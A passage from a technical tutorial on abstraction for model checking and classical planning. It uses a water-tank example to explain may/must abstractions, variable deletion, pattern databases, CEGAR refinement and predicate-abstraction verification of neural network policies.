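The tank needs only two formulas, "the tank has overflowed" and "the drain is blocked", which give four abstract states. In variant A, both formulas start false. Fetching the key changes neither, and filling changes neither as long as the drain is clear. The search therefore visits only one abstract state, which proves that the tank is safe. In variant B, the drain can clog. From the resulting abstract state, "fill" can lead to an overflow, because in some of the concrete states it represents the level is high and the operator has the key, so the alarm is correct. The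 same four abstract states would be enough if the model recorded the level in millimetres instead of three grades.

### Removing variables from a voting model

Jamroga and Kim (2023), in *Practical Abstraction for Model Checking of Multi-Agent Systems*, remove variables from models of several interacting agents, such as voters and an election authority. Each agent is a graph of locations (for example, "has received the ballot"), and the edges carry conditions and variable updates. The user picks the variables to remove, and a program then produces one of two abstract models without generating the full set of concrete states.

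The may-abstraction is an over-approximation and follows the existential rule, so one witness is enough for an arrow. In the must-abstraction, an arrow requires that every concrete state that $a$ stands for can move to one that $a'$ stands for:

$$\forall s \text{ with } \alpha(s) = a \ \ \exists s' \text{ with } \alpha(s') = a' : \ (s, s') \in R.$$

Nejati and colleagues mark these arrows as definite. A path made of must-arrows always has a concrete counterpart, since the system can make the next move from whichever concrete state it is in. For the tank without its drain, "fetch, fill" is such a path from the initial state, and it is a real plan for reaching a high level in both variants. If an ACTL* property holds in the may-abstraction, it holds in the concrete model, and if it fails in the must-abstraction, it fails in the concrete model. If it fails in the may-abstraction but holds in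 the must-abstraction, it may or may not hold in the concrete model.

To build a may-abstraction, the program proceeds as follows:

1. For each location, it collects the values that the unwanted variable could have there. It begins with the initial value and adds every value that some edge could produce, until no new ones appear.
2. It replaces each edge that mentions the variable by several copies, one for each collected value, and writes that value in place of the variable.
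3. It deletes the variable along with all assignments to it.

The first step of a must-abstraction starts with all possible values and discards any that might be unreachable, which leaves at most one value per location.

For the tank, the first step separates the two variants, which plain existential abstraction failed to do because it allowed an unreachable witness. In variant A nothing ever changes the drain, so the program would collect only the value "clear". "Fill" then has a single copy, in which the drain is clear and no overflow can occur, and the model checker can prove variant A safe even without $D$. In variant B the program would collect both values, and the alarm remains. Excluding unreachable witnesses is sound because the induction along a path uses only states reachable from the start.

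Jamroga and Kim tested the method on a simplified model of postal voting. Each voter declares whether to receive the election package by post or in person, receives it, and returns the forms, filled in or blank. The authority sends out the packages, collects the forms and counts the valid votes. The property to check was resistance to ballot stuffing: the authority never counts more votes than it has sent packages, and never sends more packages than there are voters. They tried removing each voter's memory of the vote and of the signature, removing the information about delivery at the later stages, and removing both. The last option gave the smallest models. With three candidates, the model checker UPPAAL needed the following on a laptop:

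| Voters | States, full model | Time (seconds) | States, both removed | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 236,000 | 0.95 | 5,940 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 5.16 million | 24.95 | 42,100 | 0.39 |
| 6 | out of memory | – | 297,000 | 4.70 |
| 7 | out of memory | – | 2.08 million | 30.75 |
| 8 | out of memory | – | 14.4 million | 348.99 |

Generating the abstract models added at most eight seconds in these cases. The largest election that UPPAAL could verify grew from five voters to eight with three candidates, and from six to nine with one. The gain is modest, despite a reduction of more than a hundredfold at five voters, because each additional voter multiplies the number of abstract states by about seven. Every check that finished returned "true", so the variables that Jamroga and Kim removed were irrelevant to ballot stuffing.

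Jamroga and Kim tested must-abstractions on a property that fails, that every voter has been sent a package by the time the authority collects the votes. The abstractions did not noticeably reduce the running time, because UPPAAL examines states as it generates them and found a violation almost immediately even in the full model. Finding one bad path is often easier than proving that none exists, which requires visiting every reachable state.

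The second case study in *Practical Model Reductions for Verification of Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga and Kim, 2023) models a ring of AI agents that gather data, learn and share what they have learned, while an attacker impersonates one of them and passes on a poor model. Jamroga and Kim discarded all the agents' variables except the quality of each agent's model. With five agents, including the attacker, this cut the number of states from 21 million to 150,000 and the time from 123 seconds to 1.2. The largest system they could check grew from five agents to seven.

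These results depend on the user choosing the variables well. In a later study of voting models with continuous time, *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), an abstraction that removed the variables "tally" and "freq" turned out to be useless. Like a bad ranking in ABSTRIPS, a poor choice wastes time but does not lead to a wrong proof.

### How much to merge

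A coarser map can only lose proofs. If one map merges everything that another merges and more besides, every path of the finer model has an image in the coarser one, so a proof in the coarser model guarantees that the finer model is safe too. The reverse fails, as existential abstraction of the tank shows:

| What the map keeps | Abstract states | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | false alarm | alarm |
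| $L$ | 3 | false alarm | alarm |
| $L$ and $K$ | 6 | false alarm | alarm |
| $L$ and $D$ | 6 | safe | alarm |
| "overflowed" and "drain blocked" | 4 | safe | alarm |
| $L$, $K$ and $D$ | 12 | safe | alarm |

Merging all states into one is always sound but proves nothing. Exact abstractions are the other extreme. They merge states only if they agree on everything that matters for the system's behaviour, so all claims carry over in both directions, including claims that some path has a property. Clarke and colleagues found that this requirement generally allows very little simplification. Between these extremes, the number of abstract states is a poor guide to whether an abstraction will yield a proof. Two of the maps in the table keep six states, but only the one that keeps the drain yields a proof for variant A. The map with the two formulas yields the same proof with four states.

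## When deleting a variable hides a dangerous behaviour

To build an abstract model, a planner deletes a variable from the text of every action. A model checker merges states and adds a transition from one merged state to another whenever some original state in the first has a transition to some original state in the second. For many models the results are identical. They differ when the deleted variable helps determine what an action does, and the deletion can then remove the only path to a bad state.

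Ignoring preconditions, as ABSTRIPS does, never hides a dangerous behaviour, even if actions have conditional effects, because the relaxed model keeps all the variables that the conditions mention. If the model of variant B ignores the key precondition, it still contains the path fetch, fill, clog, fill. It also contains the shorter path fill, clog, fill, which variant B does not allow.

Bäckström and Jonsson call an abstraction complete if every concrete path has an abstract counterpart, and sound if every abstract path corresponds to a concrete one. Verification researchers use "sound" for what Bäckström and Jonsson call complete. An abstraction described as sound in a planning paper may therefore still hide dangerous behaviour.

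### When deletion gives the existential abstraction

Suppose an action $a$ has no conditional effects. Taking it in a state $s$ overwrites some values in $s$ with those in $\text{post}(a)$. Let $s \ltimes \text{post}(a)$ stand for the result. If $C$ is the set of variables that the abstract model keeps, then

$$(s \ltimes \text{post}(a))|_C \;=\; s|_C \ltimes \text{post}(a)|_C ,$$

because overwriting one variable does not affect any other. Taking the action and then deleting variables gives the same state as deleting the variables and then taking the shortened action.

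No concrete step is lost. If $a$ leads from $s$ to $t$, all its preconditions hold in $s$, so the shortened preconditions hold in $s|_C$. The shortened action can therefore be applied in $s|_C$, and by the equation it leads to $t|_C$.

Every arrow that the deletion produces also corresponds to a concrete transition. If the shortened action is possible in an abstract state $x$, some concrete state agrees with $x$ on the kept variables and gives the deleted variables the values that the preconditions of $a$ demand. The full action is possible in that state and leads to one that the abstract successor represents. Bäckström and Jonsson prove both directions, so deleting a variable from the text of the actions produces exactly the arrows of the existential abstraction, without any search through the concrete states.

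Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2024), in *Projection Abstractions in Planning Under the Lenses of Abstractions for MDPs*, prove a closely related result. If two concrete states look the same after the deletion, and the same action is possible in both, then the two successors also look the same. Their proof writes the effect of an action as a vector $f(a)$ that is added to the state. For a projection $\alpha$,

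$$\alpha(s + f(a)) = \alpha(s) + \alpha(f(a)),$$

and the right-hand side depends on $s$ only through $\alpha(s)$. An abstract action therefore has a single outcome. Canonaco and colleagues point out that work on abstraction in classical planning always assumes this property, and that conditional effects can destroy it.

Even with conditional effects, the derivation still holds if the conditions of all effects on kept variables mention only kept variables, because the abstract state then determines which of these effects occur. Deleting the key in the tank example meets this requirement. The key appears in a precondition of "fill", but the two effects of "fill" depend only on the level and the drain, so the six-state model without the key was enough to prove variant A safe. Deleting the drain does not meet the requirement, because the drain determines whether filling a high tank makes it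 overflow.

*Abstraction Heuristics for Factored Tasks* (Büchner, Ferber and colleagues, 2024) studies a class of problems in which any variable can be deleted without removing behaviours. In a factored task, an effect on a variable may depend on that variable's old value but not on any other variable. The effect "if $L$ = low, $L$ becomes high" has this form, and many puzzles, including Rubik's Cube, can be described with such effects. Only one case needs care. If an action is impossible because no value of some variable permits it, deleting that variable would make the action possible. This adds behaviours and removes none, and a quick check beforehand finds such actions.

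### Pattern databases and proofs that no plan exists

Planners delete variables to estimate how far a state is from the goal. They keep only a small set of variables, called a pattern, and compute the cost of an optimal abstract plan from every abstract state. They store these costs in a table, called a pattern database, and look them up while searching the concrete model.

*A General Theory of Additive State Space Abstractions* (Yang, Culberson and colleagues, 2011) gives two conditions under which abstract costs never exceed the true ones. Every concrete step must have an abstract counterpart, and the counterpart must not cost more. Every concrete plan then maps to an abstract plan that costs no more, and the cheapest abstract plan may cost even less.

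Their example is the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid with one empty square. If the abstraction ignores the numbers, only the position of the empty square matters, leaving nine abstract states. If the empty square is two moves from its goal position, the puzzle needs at least two moves. Finer abstractions give better lower bounds. For one position, keeping half of the numbers gives a lower bound of 16 moves and keeping the other half gives 12, so the solution takes at least 16.

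In an example from Canonaco and colleagues, a package has to get from one place to another, and two trucks are waiting at the destination. Dropping the trucks' locations merges 16 states into four, and the abstract plan has two steps, loading the package and unloading it. The real plan takes four steps because a truck first has to drive to the package and later drive back, so the abstract plan's length is a valid lower bound on the real plan's length.

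If the abstract model has no plan, the lower bound is infinite. The planner in *Abstraction Heuristics for Classical Planning Tasks with Conditional Effects* (Pozo and Seipp, 2025) reports a problem as unsolvable as soon as its abstract model contains no path to the goal. If the "goal" is an overflow and the abstraction has lost a concrete path to it, that report would be a false safety proof. Valid lower bounds and valid safety proofs therefore both depend on the abstraction preserving concrete paths.

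Because the verdict "no plan exists" comes with no path to replay, Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, make the planner write a certificate that an independent program can check. For unsolvability, the idea amounts to describing a set of states and proving three facts about it:

1. The initial state belongs to the set.
2. No action leads from a state in the set to one outside it.
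3. No goal state belongs to the set.

The set then contains every reachable state, and possibly some unreachable ones, so the goal cannot be reached. In the full method, the certificate also records costs, so it can prove that no plan has a cost below a given bound. Dold and colleagues show how to produce these certificates, with modest overhead, for searches that use pattern databases. Their method covers actions without conditional effects, but the three checks also make sense for the tank. In variant A, the states in which the drain is clear and the tank has not overflowed form a suitable set.

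### Six ways to remove the drain

A modeller who removes $D$ must decide what to do with the effect "if $L$ = high and $D$ = blocked, $L$ becomes overflow". Without $D$, the two variants have the same reachable abstract states, so any method that uses only the shortened actions must give both the same verdict. Since variant B is unsafe, that verdict has to be "alarm".

One option is to remove the effect along with its condition. "Fill" then raises a low tank to high and has no other effect. The search reaches three states (low without the key, low with it, and high with it) and reports that the tank never overflows. This is false for variant B, although the search ran correctly.

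The same error can occur in planning. Pozo and Seipp describe a worker who has left a document at home and has to bring it to the office in a briefcase. Moving the briefcase also moves the document, but only if the document is inside. If a planner drops the variable that records whether the document is inside, and removes the effect that depends on it, the document can never leave home in the resulting model. The planner then wrongly reports that the task is impossible.

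Another option is to keep the effect and delete only the part of its condition that mentions $D$. Filling a high tank then always causes an overflow. The model has lost the case in which the level stays high, even though the model checker's alarm for both variants makes it look cautious. Büchner and colleagues warn of this using an action that always changes one variable and sometimes changes another. If the second change becomes unconditional, the action can no longer change the first variable alone.

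In the tank example, this can hide a danger other than the overflow. Suppose each fill of a high tank strains the pump, and the second such fill burns it out. Suppose also that the pump switches off once the tank has overflowed. With a clear drain, the sequence fetch, fill, fill, fill destroys the pump. In the abstract model, the second fill already makes the tank overflow, so the third does nothing. A model checker run on the abstract model would therefore wrongly conclude that the pump never burns out.

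A third approach fixes the dropped variable at its normal value. Drains are usually clear, so the modeller writes "clear" wherever $D$ appears. The condition for an overflow is then never true, and the model is an under-approximation of variant B, containing only the real paths on which the drain doesn't clog. For variant A the model is exact, because $D$ never has any other value. The modeller has to establish that $D$ is constant before deleting it, as Jamroga and Kim's program does when it collects the values a variable can have. Fixing $D$ at its worst value doesn't work in general, because a blocked drain is the worst case for an overflow, but the pump burns out only if the drain is clear.

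The modeller could also forbid an action whenever its outcome depends on something the model leaves out. Nebel (2011), in *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms*, adopts a similar rule for partly known states: an action leads to an "illegal" result if the unknown part would affect which conditional effects occur. Nebel describes this rule as an arbitrary choice among several. It is reasonable for planning that allows only steps with predictable results, but a safety proof must also cover the case where someone fills the tank anyway. Under this rule, nobody in the model can fill a high tank, so no overflow is reachable in either variant.

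The sixth way is to allow every outcome, and it is the only one that always keeps every concrete path. Pozo and Seipp compute the successors of an abstract state as follows:

1. If the kept preconditions do not hold, the action is impossible.
2. Otherwise, each kept variable may retain its value or take the value of any effect that could occur, given what the abstract state records.
3. If an effect is certain to occur, because its condition mentions only kept variables and holds, the variable takes the new value and no other.
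4. Every combination of the remaining values is a possible successor.

For the tank, this gives the arrows of the existential abstraction. The effect on a low tank is certain, but a high tank may or may not overflow.

Because the fourth step treats the variables as independent, the procedure may add arrows without a witness in larger models, as Clarke and colleagues' shortcut through the program text does. Avoiding all such arrows means deciding whether each abstract arrow has a concrete witness. According to Pozo and Seipp, citing Büchner and colleagues, this is NP-hard even for projections, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. A program can try both values of a single dropped two-valued variable, but $n$ such variables have $2^n$ combinations of values.

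The extra arrows make planners' estimates less accurate. *An Empirical Study of the Effects of Spurious Transitions on Abstraction-based Heuristics (2017)* explains that abstract states without a reachable counterpart can create shortcuts, which make the goal look closer than it is, and can also enlarge the pattern database. The less accurate estimates are tolerable in practice. Pozo and Seipp tested their methods on 1,963 problems with conditional effects from 21 domains. Their best combination of abstractions solved 1,270, compared with 1,211 for symbolic search, the strongest earlier method.

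### Safe states and bad states

The definition of safety may mention the dropped variable too. A planner's goal is usually a list of requirements that must all hold, and projection deletes the ones that concern the dropped variable. With fewer requirements, more states count as goals. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the list describes.

Suppose the condition describes bad states, for instance "the level is high and the drain is blocked". If we delete the drain variable, every state with a high level counts as bad. The model checker then raises a false alarm for variant A, but it doesn't miss any bad states.

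Now suppose the list describes safe states. The rule for leaving the tank unattended overnight might require that the level is low and the drain is clear. Nobody fetches the key at night, so the level stays low. If the modeller deletes the drain from the rule, only "the level is low" remains, and the model checker confirms it for both variants. But in variant B the drain may clog during the night, which breaks the original rule. The mistake is to call an abstract state safe because one of the states it represents is safe, when all of them must be. The actions don't cause this error, because the abstract model contains an image of every concrete path.

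The table lists the results. Except in the last two rows, the property is that the tank never overflows.

| Operation | Filling a high tank leads to | Variant A | Variant B | Keeps every concrete path? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignore the key precondition, keep $D$ | high or overflow, depending on $D$ | safe | alarm | yes |
| remove the effect that depends on $D$ | high | safe | "safe" (wrong) | no |
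| keep the effect, delete $D$ from its condition | overflow | false alarm | alarm | no |
| fix $D$ at "clear" | high | safe | "safe" (wrong) | only in variant A |
| forbid "fill" if its outcome depends on $D$ | nothing (not allowed) | safe | "safe" (wrong) | no |
| allow every outcome | high or overflow | false alarm | alarm | yes |
| allow every outcome, delete $D$ from a list of bad states | high or overflow | false alarm | alarm | yes |
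| allow every outcome, delete $D$ from a list of safe states | nobody fills at night | safe | "safe" (wrong) | yes, but bad states count as safe |

Some of the operations give the right verdict for variant A, but this is no evidence in their favour, because they give the same verdict for variant B, where it is wrong. A certificate like those of Dold and colleagues would expose the problem. A search that misses the overflow would produce as its certificate the set of all states in which the tank is low or high. A checker using the full model of variant B would reject this set, because it contains a state with a high tank, a blocked drain and the key in hand, and filling the tank from there leads out of the set. It would also reject the set for variant A, where the verdict is correct but a valid proof has to mention that the drain is clear. The check requires a full model that contains the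 drain, so it can detect a faulty deletion but not a drain that nobody modelled.

### One action for each case

Many planners cannot handle conditional effects, so their users rewrite the problem first. They replace each action that has such effects with several actions, one for each case, and turn the conditions into preconditions. For the tank, "fill" becomes four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effect |
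|---|---|---|
| fill a low tank | $K$ = held, $L$ = low | $L$ becomes high |
| fill a high tank, drain clear | $K$ = held, $L$ = high, $D$ = clear | none |
| fill a high tank, drain blocked | $K$ = held, $L$ = high, $D$ = blocked | $L$ becomes overflow |
| fill an overflowed tank | $K$ = held, $L$ = overflow | none |

All the effects are now unconditional, so deleting $D$ gives exactly the existential abstraction. The two actions for a high tank lose the precondition that distinguished them, and both become possible whenever the level is high and the operator has the key. The list should also include the cases in which nothing happens. If filling a high tank also strains the pump, leaving out the case with the clear drain would again hide the burnt-out pump.

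The disadvantage is the number of actions. Nebel's example is LaTeX, a program for typesetting documents. Running it always produces an output file, but the citations are correct only if a bibliography file is present, and the index only if an index file is present. Covering all the cases takes four actions, and ten independent conditions would take 1,024. In the worst case, every action needs a separate version for every state. Canonaco and colleagues give this as $|A||S|$ actions, where $|A|$ is the number of original actions and $|S|$ the number of states. For variant B, that is at most 36. For Atari video games, which have few actions whose effects depend heavily on the state of the game, they consider it infeasible even to write the model down.

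Nebel proved that a rewriting can avoid this growth only if it lets plans lengthen more than in proportion to their original length. Such compact rewritings exist, for example ones that spread the effects of one action over several steps. Pozo and Seipp report that the resulting problems are often too hard for planners to solve, because the search usually grows exponentially with the length of the plan.

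Splitting also lets the planner choose which version of "fill" happens. In the full model, the drain determines which version is possible, but once $D$ is gone, both versions for a high tank are available. Büchner and colleagues use the term angelic nondeterminism for outcomes that the planner may choose. Letting the planner choose is right for a lower bound, which has to hold even if everything goes well. It is also right for an overflow search, which should find the bad outcome whenever there is one.

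But it is wrong for a proof that a particular plan is safe. In the abstract model, a planner can top up a high tank by choosing "fill a high tank, drain clear", which never causes an overflow. The operator has only one valve to open, and whether the tank then overflows depends on the drain. A proof about the operator's plan therefore has to cover both versions every time the operator fills a high tank.

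### A test for an omitted variable

A model has this error if the omitted variable can change a kept variable, or affect how that kept variable changes, and the model doesn't allow every such change.

The causal graph helps answer the first question. Katz and Domshlak use it to break planning problems into parts. It has an arrow from one variable to another if some action that changes the second has a precondition or an effect on the first. For models with conditional effects, it also needs an arrow from each variable in a condition to the variable that the effect changes. If no arrow leads from the omitted variable to a kept one, omitting it cannot remove a path.

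If there is an arrow, it matters whether it comes from a precondition or from the condition of an effect. The arrow from the key to the level comes from a precondition, so forgetting the key only lets people fill the tank more often. The arrow from the drain to the level comes from the condition of an effect, so the reader must check what "fill" does to a high tank in the abstract model. If the level can either stay high or overflow, the model covers the drain's effect. If the model contains only one of these outcomes, the reader needs a separate proof that the other cannot happen.

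The reader does not have to know why the drain might clog. Leaves, rust or a dropped glove can affect the level only through the drain, so a model that allows an overflow at every fill of a high tank covers them all. But an omitted variable may also affect the level without involving the drain. If rain can fill the tank, for example, a model without the weather passes the test only if it lets the level rise at any time, even when nobody holds the key.

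## Refining an abstraction with counterexamples

Dropping a variable and allowing every outcome it could cause gives a sound model, but the model may raise false alarms. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) automates checking whether an alarm is false and finding which detail to put back. The program checks whether the reported path can be followed in the concrete model. If it can't, the alarm is false, and the step where the path fails shows where the abstract model is too coarse.

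Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003), describe the method as a loop:

1. Build a coarse over-approximation of the concrete model.
2. Search it for a path to a bad state. If there is none, report that the concrete model is safe and stop.
3. Otherwise, replay the path on the concrete model. If some concrete path matches it, report that path and stop.
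4. If none does, find the step where the replay fails, split the abstract state there so that this path disappears, and return to step 2.

The initial model merges two concrete states if they agree on every condition in the program or the property. It also ignores variables that are only distantly connected to the property.

### Replaying a counterexample

An abstract state may stand for millions of concrete ones, so the program does not try concrete paths one at a time. It computes sets of states. Let $a_0, \dots, a_n$ be the abstract path, and let $\alpha^{-1}(a)$ be the set of concrete states that $a$ stands for. With $I$ and $R$ again the concrete initial states and transitions,

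$$S_0 = I \cap \alpha^{-1}(a_0), \qquad S_{i+1} = \{\, t \in \alpha^{-1}(a_{i+1}) : (s,t) \in R \text{ for some } s \in S_i \,\}.$$

The set $S_i$ contains every state that a concrete path can reach by following the abstract path up to $a_i$. If $S_n$ contains a bad state, the counterexample is real. If any of the sets is empty, no concrete path matches the whole abstract path, so the counterexample is spurious.

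Suppose $S_i$ is the last set that is not empty. Clarke and colleagues call $a_i$ the failure state and sort the concrete states it stands for into three groups. The dead-end states are those in $S_i$, which the replay reaches but which have no transition into $a_{i+1}$. The witnesses have such a transition, but the replay does not reach them. At least one witness must exist, because otherwise existential abstraction would not have included the arrow from $a_i$ to $a_{i+1}$. The remaining states are irrelevant. The path disappears once no abstract state contains both a dead-end state and a witness.

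Irrelevant states may go on either side of the split, and the choice affects how many abstract states the new model has. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the split that adds the fewest is NP-hard, though it is easy when there are no irrelevant states. Their program therefore treats irrelevant states as witnesses, which always removes the path but may add more detail than necessary.

### Running the loop on both tanks

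Take the six-state model without the drain, in which filling a high tank can lead to either high or overflow. The search reports fetch, fill, fill. In variant A, the replay goes as follows:

| Abstract state on the path | Concrete states that the replay reaches |
|---|---|
| (low, no key) | (low, clear, no key) |
| (low, held) | (low, clear, held) |
| (high, held) | (high, clear, held) |
| (overflow, held) | none |

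The failure state (high, held) stands for both a dead-end state, where the drain is clear, and a witness, where it is blocked. The two differ only in $D$. If the abstraction map treats each variable separately, splitting the failure state restores $D$ throughout the model. The next search visits three states and finds no overflow, which proves variant A safe.

In variant B, the first replay fails at the same place. The abstract path contains no step in which the drain could clog, so the drain is still clear at the second fill. The program restores $D$ and searches again. This time it finds fetch, fill, clog, fill, and the replay succeeds. If the first search had returned a longer path that stays at (high, held) for one extra step, the drain would have clogged during that step and the first replay would have succeeded. A failed replay therefore rules out only the abstract path that was replayed,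 and a program that dismissed the alarm after the first failure would wrongly report that the tank is safe.

The loop can also restore details that the proof does not need, because the reason one path fails may not be the reason they all do. Suppose the initial model keeps only the level. The search finds the path low, high, overflow, and the replay fails at the first step because the operator has no key. Restoring the key removes this path, but the next search finds another false alarm, and the program has to restore the drain as well. It ends up with twelve abstract states, although the six that record $L$ and $D$ would have been enough.

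Clarke and colleagues tried the method on a Fujitsu multimedia processor. Engineers had already reduced its description by hand from 61,500 lines to 10,600, but this version still had about 500 registers, and two other model checkers failed on it. Clarke and colleagues' program abstracted 144 variables, needed three refinements and found a previously unnoticed bug. On a smaller design, a PCI bus, it took 546 seconds, compared with 2,343 for a model checker that only removed variables with no influence on the property. It saved little time on three designs that that model checker could already check in under a minute.

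### When the loop ends

For a finite concrete model, the loop always ends. Each refinement splits at least one abstract state into nonempty parts, so the number of abstract states grows each time but cannot exceed the number of concrete states. If the two numbers become equal, the models are identical and no counterexample can be spurious. For the tank, the six-state model can be refined at most six times. For a system with $2^{500}$ states, the loop is still guaranteed to end, but not necessarily within a human lifetime.

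The guarantee extends to some claims that something eventually happens. A counterexample to such a claim can be a path that ends in an endless loop, and Clarke and colleagues show that replaying a finite number of rounds is enough to check it. If the smallest abstract state in the loop stands for $m$ concrete states, a replay that completes $m + 1$ rounds must visit one of those concrete states twice, which gives a real endless loop. If the replay gets stuck earlier, the counterexample is spurious.

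With infinitely many states, the counting argument fails and the loop may run forever. For example, suppose two counters, $x$ and $y$, both start at zero and have no upper limit. Each step either adds one to both or, if both are positive, subtracts one from both. The bad states are those with $x = 0$ and $y > 0$. The system never reaches a bad state, because $x$ and $y$ are always equal.

If the program refines only by comparing a counter with a fixed number, it may never finish. When the initial model records whether each counter is zero, it contains a path that goes up one step and comes down to $x = 0$, $y > 0$, with $(1, 2)$ as the witness for the last step. The replay fails because the real system is at $(1, 1)$. The program can then separate the value 1 from larger values, but a path that goes up two steps fails the same way, with $(2, 3)$ as the witness. However many values the program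 separates, all larger ones still share an abstract state, which includes pairs where $x$ and $y$ differ. Using the formula $x = y$ would end the search at once. A better program might find this formula, but no program can succeed on every system of this kind, because unbounded counters can encode the halting problem, which no algorithm solves.

### Repairing a plan or repairing the model

ABSTRIPS also adds detail to a coarse model, but it keeps the abstract path and repairs it by inserting steps. It restores preconditions one level at a time, in a fixed order, even those that caused no trouble. CEGAR discards the path, changes the model where the replay failed, and searches again.

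When a plan exists, both methods can find it. ABSTRIPS inserts "fetch" before "fill". CEGAR splits the abstract state for a low tank into one with the key and one without, and the next search returns the whole plan, "fetch, fill".

The difference matters when no path exists. Suppose a planner like ABSTRIPS has to make the tank overflow in variant A and at first ignores that this requires a blocked drain. It finds the plan fetch, fill, fill. At the next level it finds no action that blocks the drain, so it backtracks to another abstract plan, perhaps one that fetches the key twice. Every abstract plan fails for the same reason, but the planner has to try them all. When CEGAR splits the high tank by its drain, it removes every abstract path on which a high tank with a clear drain overflows, including paths that the search has not yet found. Because CEGAR changes the model in this way, a finite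 number of failures can settle a claim about all paths.

### Cartesian abstractions in planning

Planning researchers later adopted the loop. In *Counterexample-Guided Cartesian Abstraction Refinement for Classical Planning*, Seipp and Helmert (2018) replace the bad states with goal states, so a spurious counterexample becomes an abstract plan that does not work in the original problem. Their loop starts with a single abstract state and splits one abstract state at a time.

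This requires a kind of abstraction that permits small changes. A projection can only restore a variable everywhere, which at least doubles the number of abstract states. In a Cartesian abstraction, each abstract state is a product of sets

$$A_1 \times A_2 \times \dots \times A_n,$$

where $A_i$ contains the values that variable $i$ may have. For the tank, one abstract state could be "level high, drain clear, key held or not". A split divides one of these sets in one abstract state and leaves the rest of the model alone. The program can also check quickly whether an action leads from one abstract state to another, by looking at each variable in turn. This matters because the loop may perform millions of such checks.

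Since classical planning has one initial state and deterministic actions, the replay needs to follow only one concrete state. It can fail in three ways: the next action's preconditions do not hold, the action leads to a state outside the next abstract state, or the path ends in a state that is not a goal.

The tank shows how uneven the resulting model can be. Let the "goal" be an overflow in variant A, and use the version of the tank with a separate fill action for each case, because the method does not handle conditional effects. If several variables could remove the same failure, Seipp and Helmert choose the one that the program has already divided most finely in that abstract state. Their rules then give this run:

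| Abstract plan for an overflow | Why the replay fails | Split |
|---|---|---|
| no action at all | the tank has not overflowed | overflow from low or high |
| fill | the tank is low, not high | low from high |
| fill, fill | the operator has no key | low tank, by key |
| fetch, fill, fill | the drain is clear | high tank, by drain |
| the same, reaching a high tank with a blocked drain | the high tank has a clear drain | low tank with key, by drain |
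| the same, with the drain blocked right after "fetch" | the drain is still clear | low tank without key, by drain |

After the sixth split no abstract plan is left, so the overflow is unreachable. The final model has seven abstract states. It records the key only while the tank is low, and neither the key nor the drain once the tank has overflowed. The last two splits record the drain progressively earlier on the path, back to the initial state, where it is known to be clear. In variant B the same six splits occur, and the search then returns a plan that works: fetch, fill, clog, fill, or one of its reorderings.

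Seipp and Helmert rarely run the loop to its end. The model is an over-approximation at every stage, so it gives valid lower bounds on plan length throughout. They stop when time or memory runs out and use the bounds to guide a search of the concrete model. In their example, a robot has to carry a ball to another room. As the model grows from one abstract state to five, the lower bound goes from 0 to 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the three-step plan works.

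On larger problems, further splits raise the bound more and more slowly. Seipp and Helmert therefore build several small abstractions and divide the cost of each action among them, so that the sum of the bounds is still a valid bound. A single Cartesian abstraction was competitive in only a few of the domains from past planning competitions, but collections of them outperformed the other leading abstraction methods in many domains. Researchers have since extended the loop to obtain bounds for problems whose actions have probabilistic outcomes. Stopping the loop early is less useful in verification, because a model that still contains a path to a bad state cannot show whether the system is safe.

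### Testing the loop on neural policies

A policy assigns an action to every state. To prove a policy safe, a verifier needs to consider only the transitions that occur when the policy chooses the actions. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, build an abstract model of these transitions for policies given by neural networks. As in ordinary predicate abstraction, each abstract state groups the concrete states that agree on a set of chosen formulas, and a transition labelled with the action $l$ from one abstract state to another requires a concrete state $s$ in the first where $l$ is possible and leads into the second. Their model also requires the policy $\pi$ to choose $l$ in that same concrete state, so that $\pi(s) = l$.

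A constraint solver looks for these witnesses. Each query concerns one decision, so it contains one copy of the network. Bounded model checking instead puts a sequence of decisions into a single query, with a copy of the network for every step.

In this first version, people chose the formulas by hand, and the running time depended heavily on how many they chose. Each query is slow to solve if there are too few formulas, because it covers a large region of possible inputs to the network, but the number of abstract states grows very large if there are too many. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) instead uses a CEGAR loop to choose the formulas, starting with none.

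When a policy chooses the actions, a counterexample can also be spurious because it includes an action the policy would not choose. Suppose a policy for variant B fetches the key, fills the tank if the level is low, and does nothing once the level is high. If the abstract model merges low and high, the merged state contains both a low tank, where the policy chooses "fill", and a high tank with a blocked drain, where "fill" causes an overflow. With coarse enough formulas, the search can return the counterexample fetch, fill, clog, fill. The tank can perform every step, so a replay that ignores the policy succeeds. But the policy never fills a high tank, so this overflow would not occur.

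To remove such a counterexample, the program has to separate states in which the policy chooses the action from states in which it does not. The exact boundary between them can be very complicated, so Vinzent and colleagues approximate it with a method they call witness splitting. They compare the state that the replay reached with the witness for the abstract arrow, and for each variable on which the two differ, they add a formula that separates the two values. In the tank example, this separates a high level from a low one. An alternative method, which separates the reached state from all other states, was faster on some easy problems but solved three fewer overall.

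The replay tests only one concrete path in each round, so it may reject a counterexample that another concrete path would have confirmed. Testing all of them would again require a query with many copies of the network. Vinzent and colleagues prove that the loop still reaches the right answer after finitely many rounds, because every refinement separates at least two states and the number of states is finite.

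They tested 27 policies, each a network with two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons. In the block-stacking problems, a state is unsafe if too many blocks lie on the table. In the 8-puzzle, certain tile positions are unsafe, and in the transport problem a truck must not overload a bridge. Moving a block or tile could fail at random, and the verifier had to cover both outcomes. With witness splitting and a limit of 12 hours per policy, the results were:

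| Problem | Policies | Proved safe | Shown unsafe | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 blocks | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 blocks | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 8-puzzle | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| transport | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| total | 27 | 14 | 6 | 7 |

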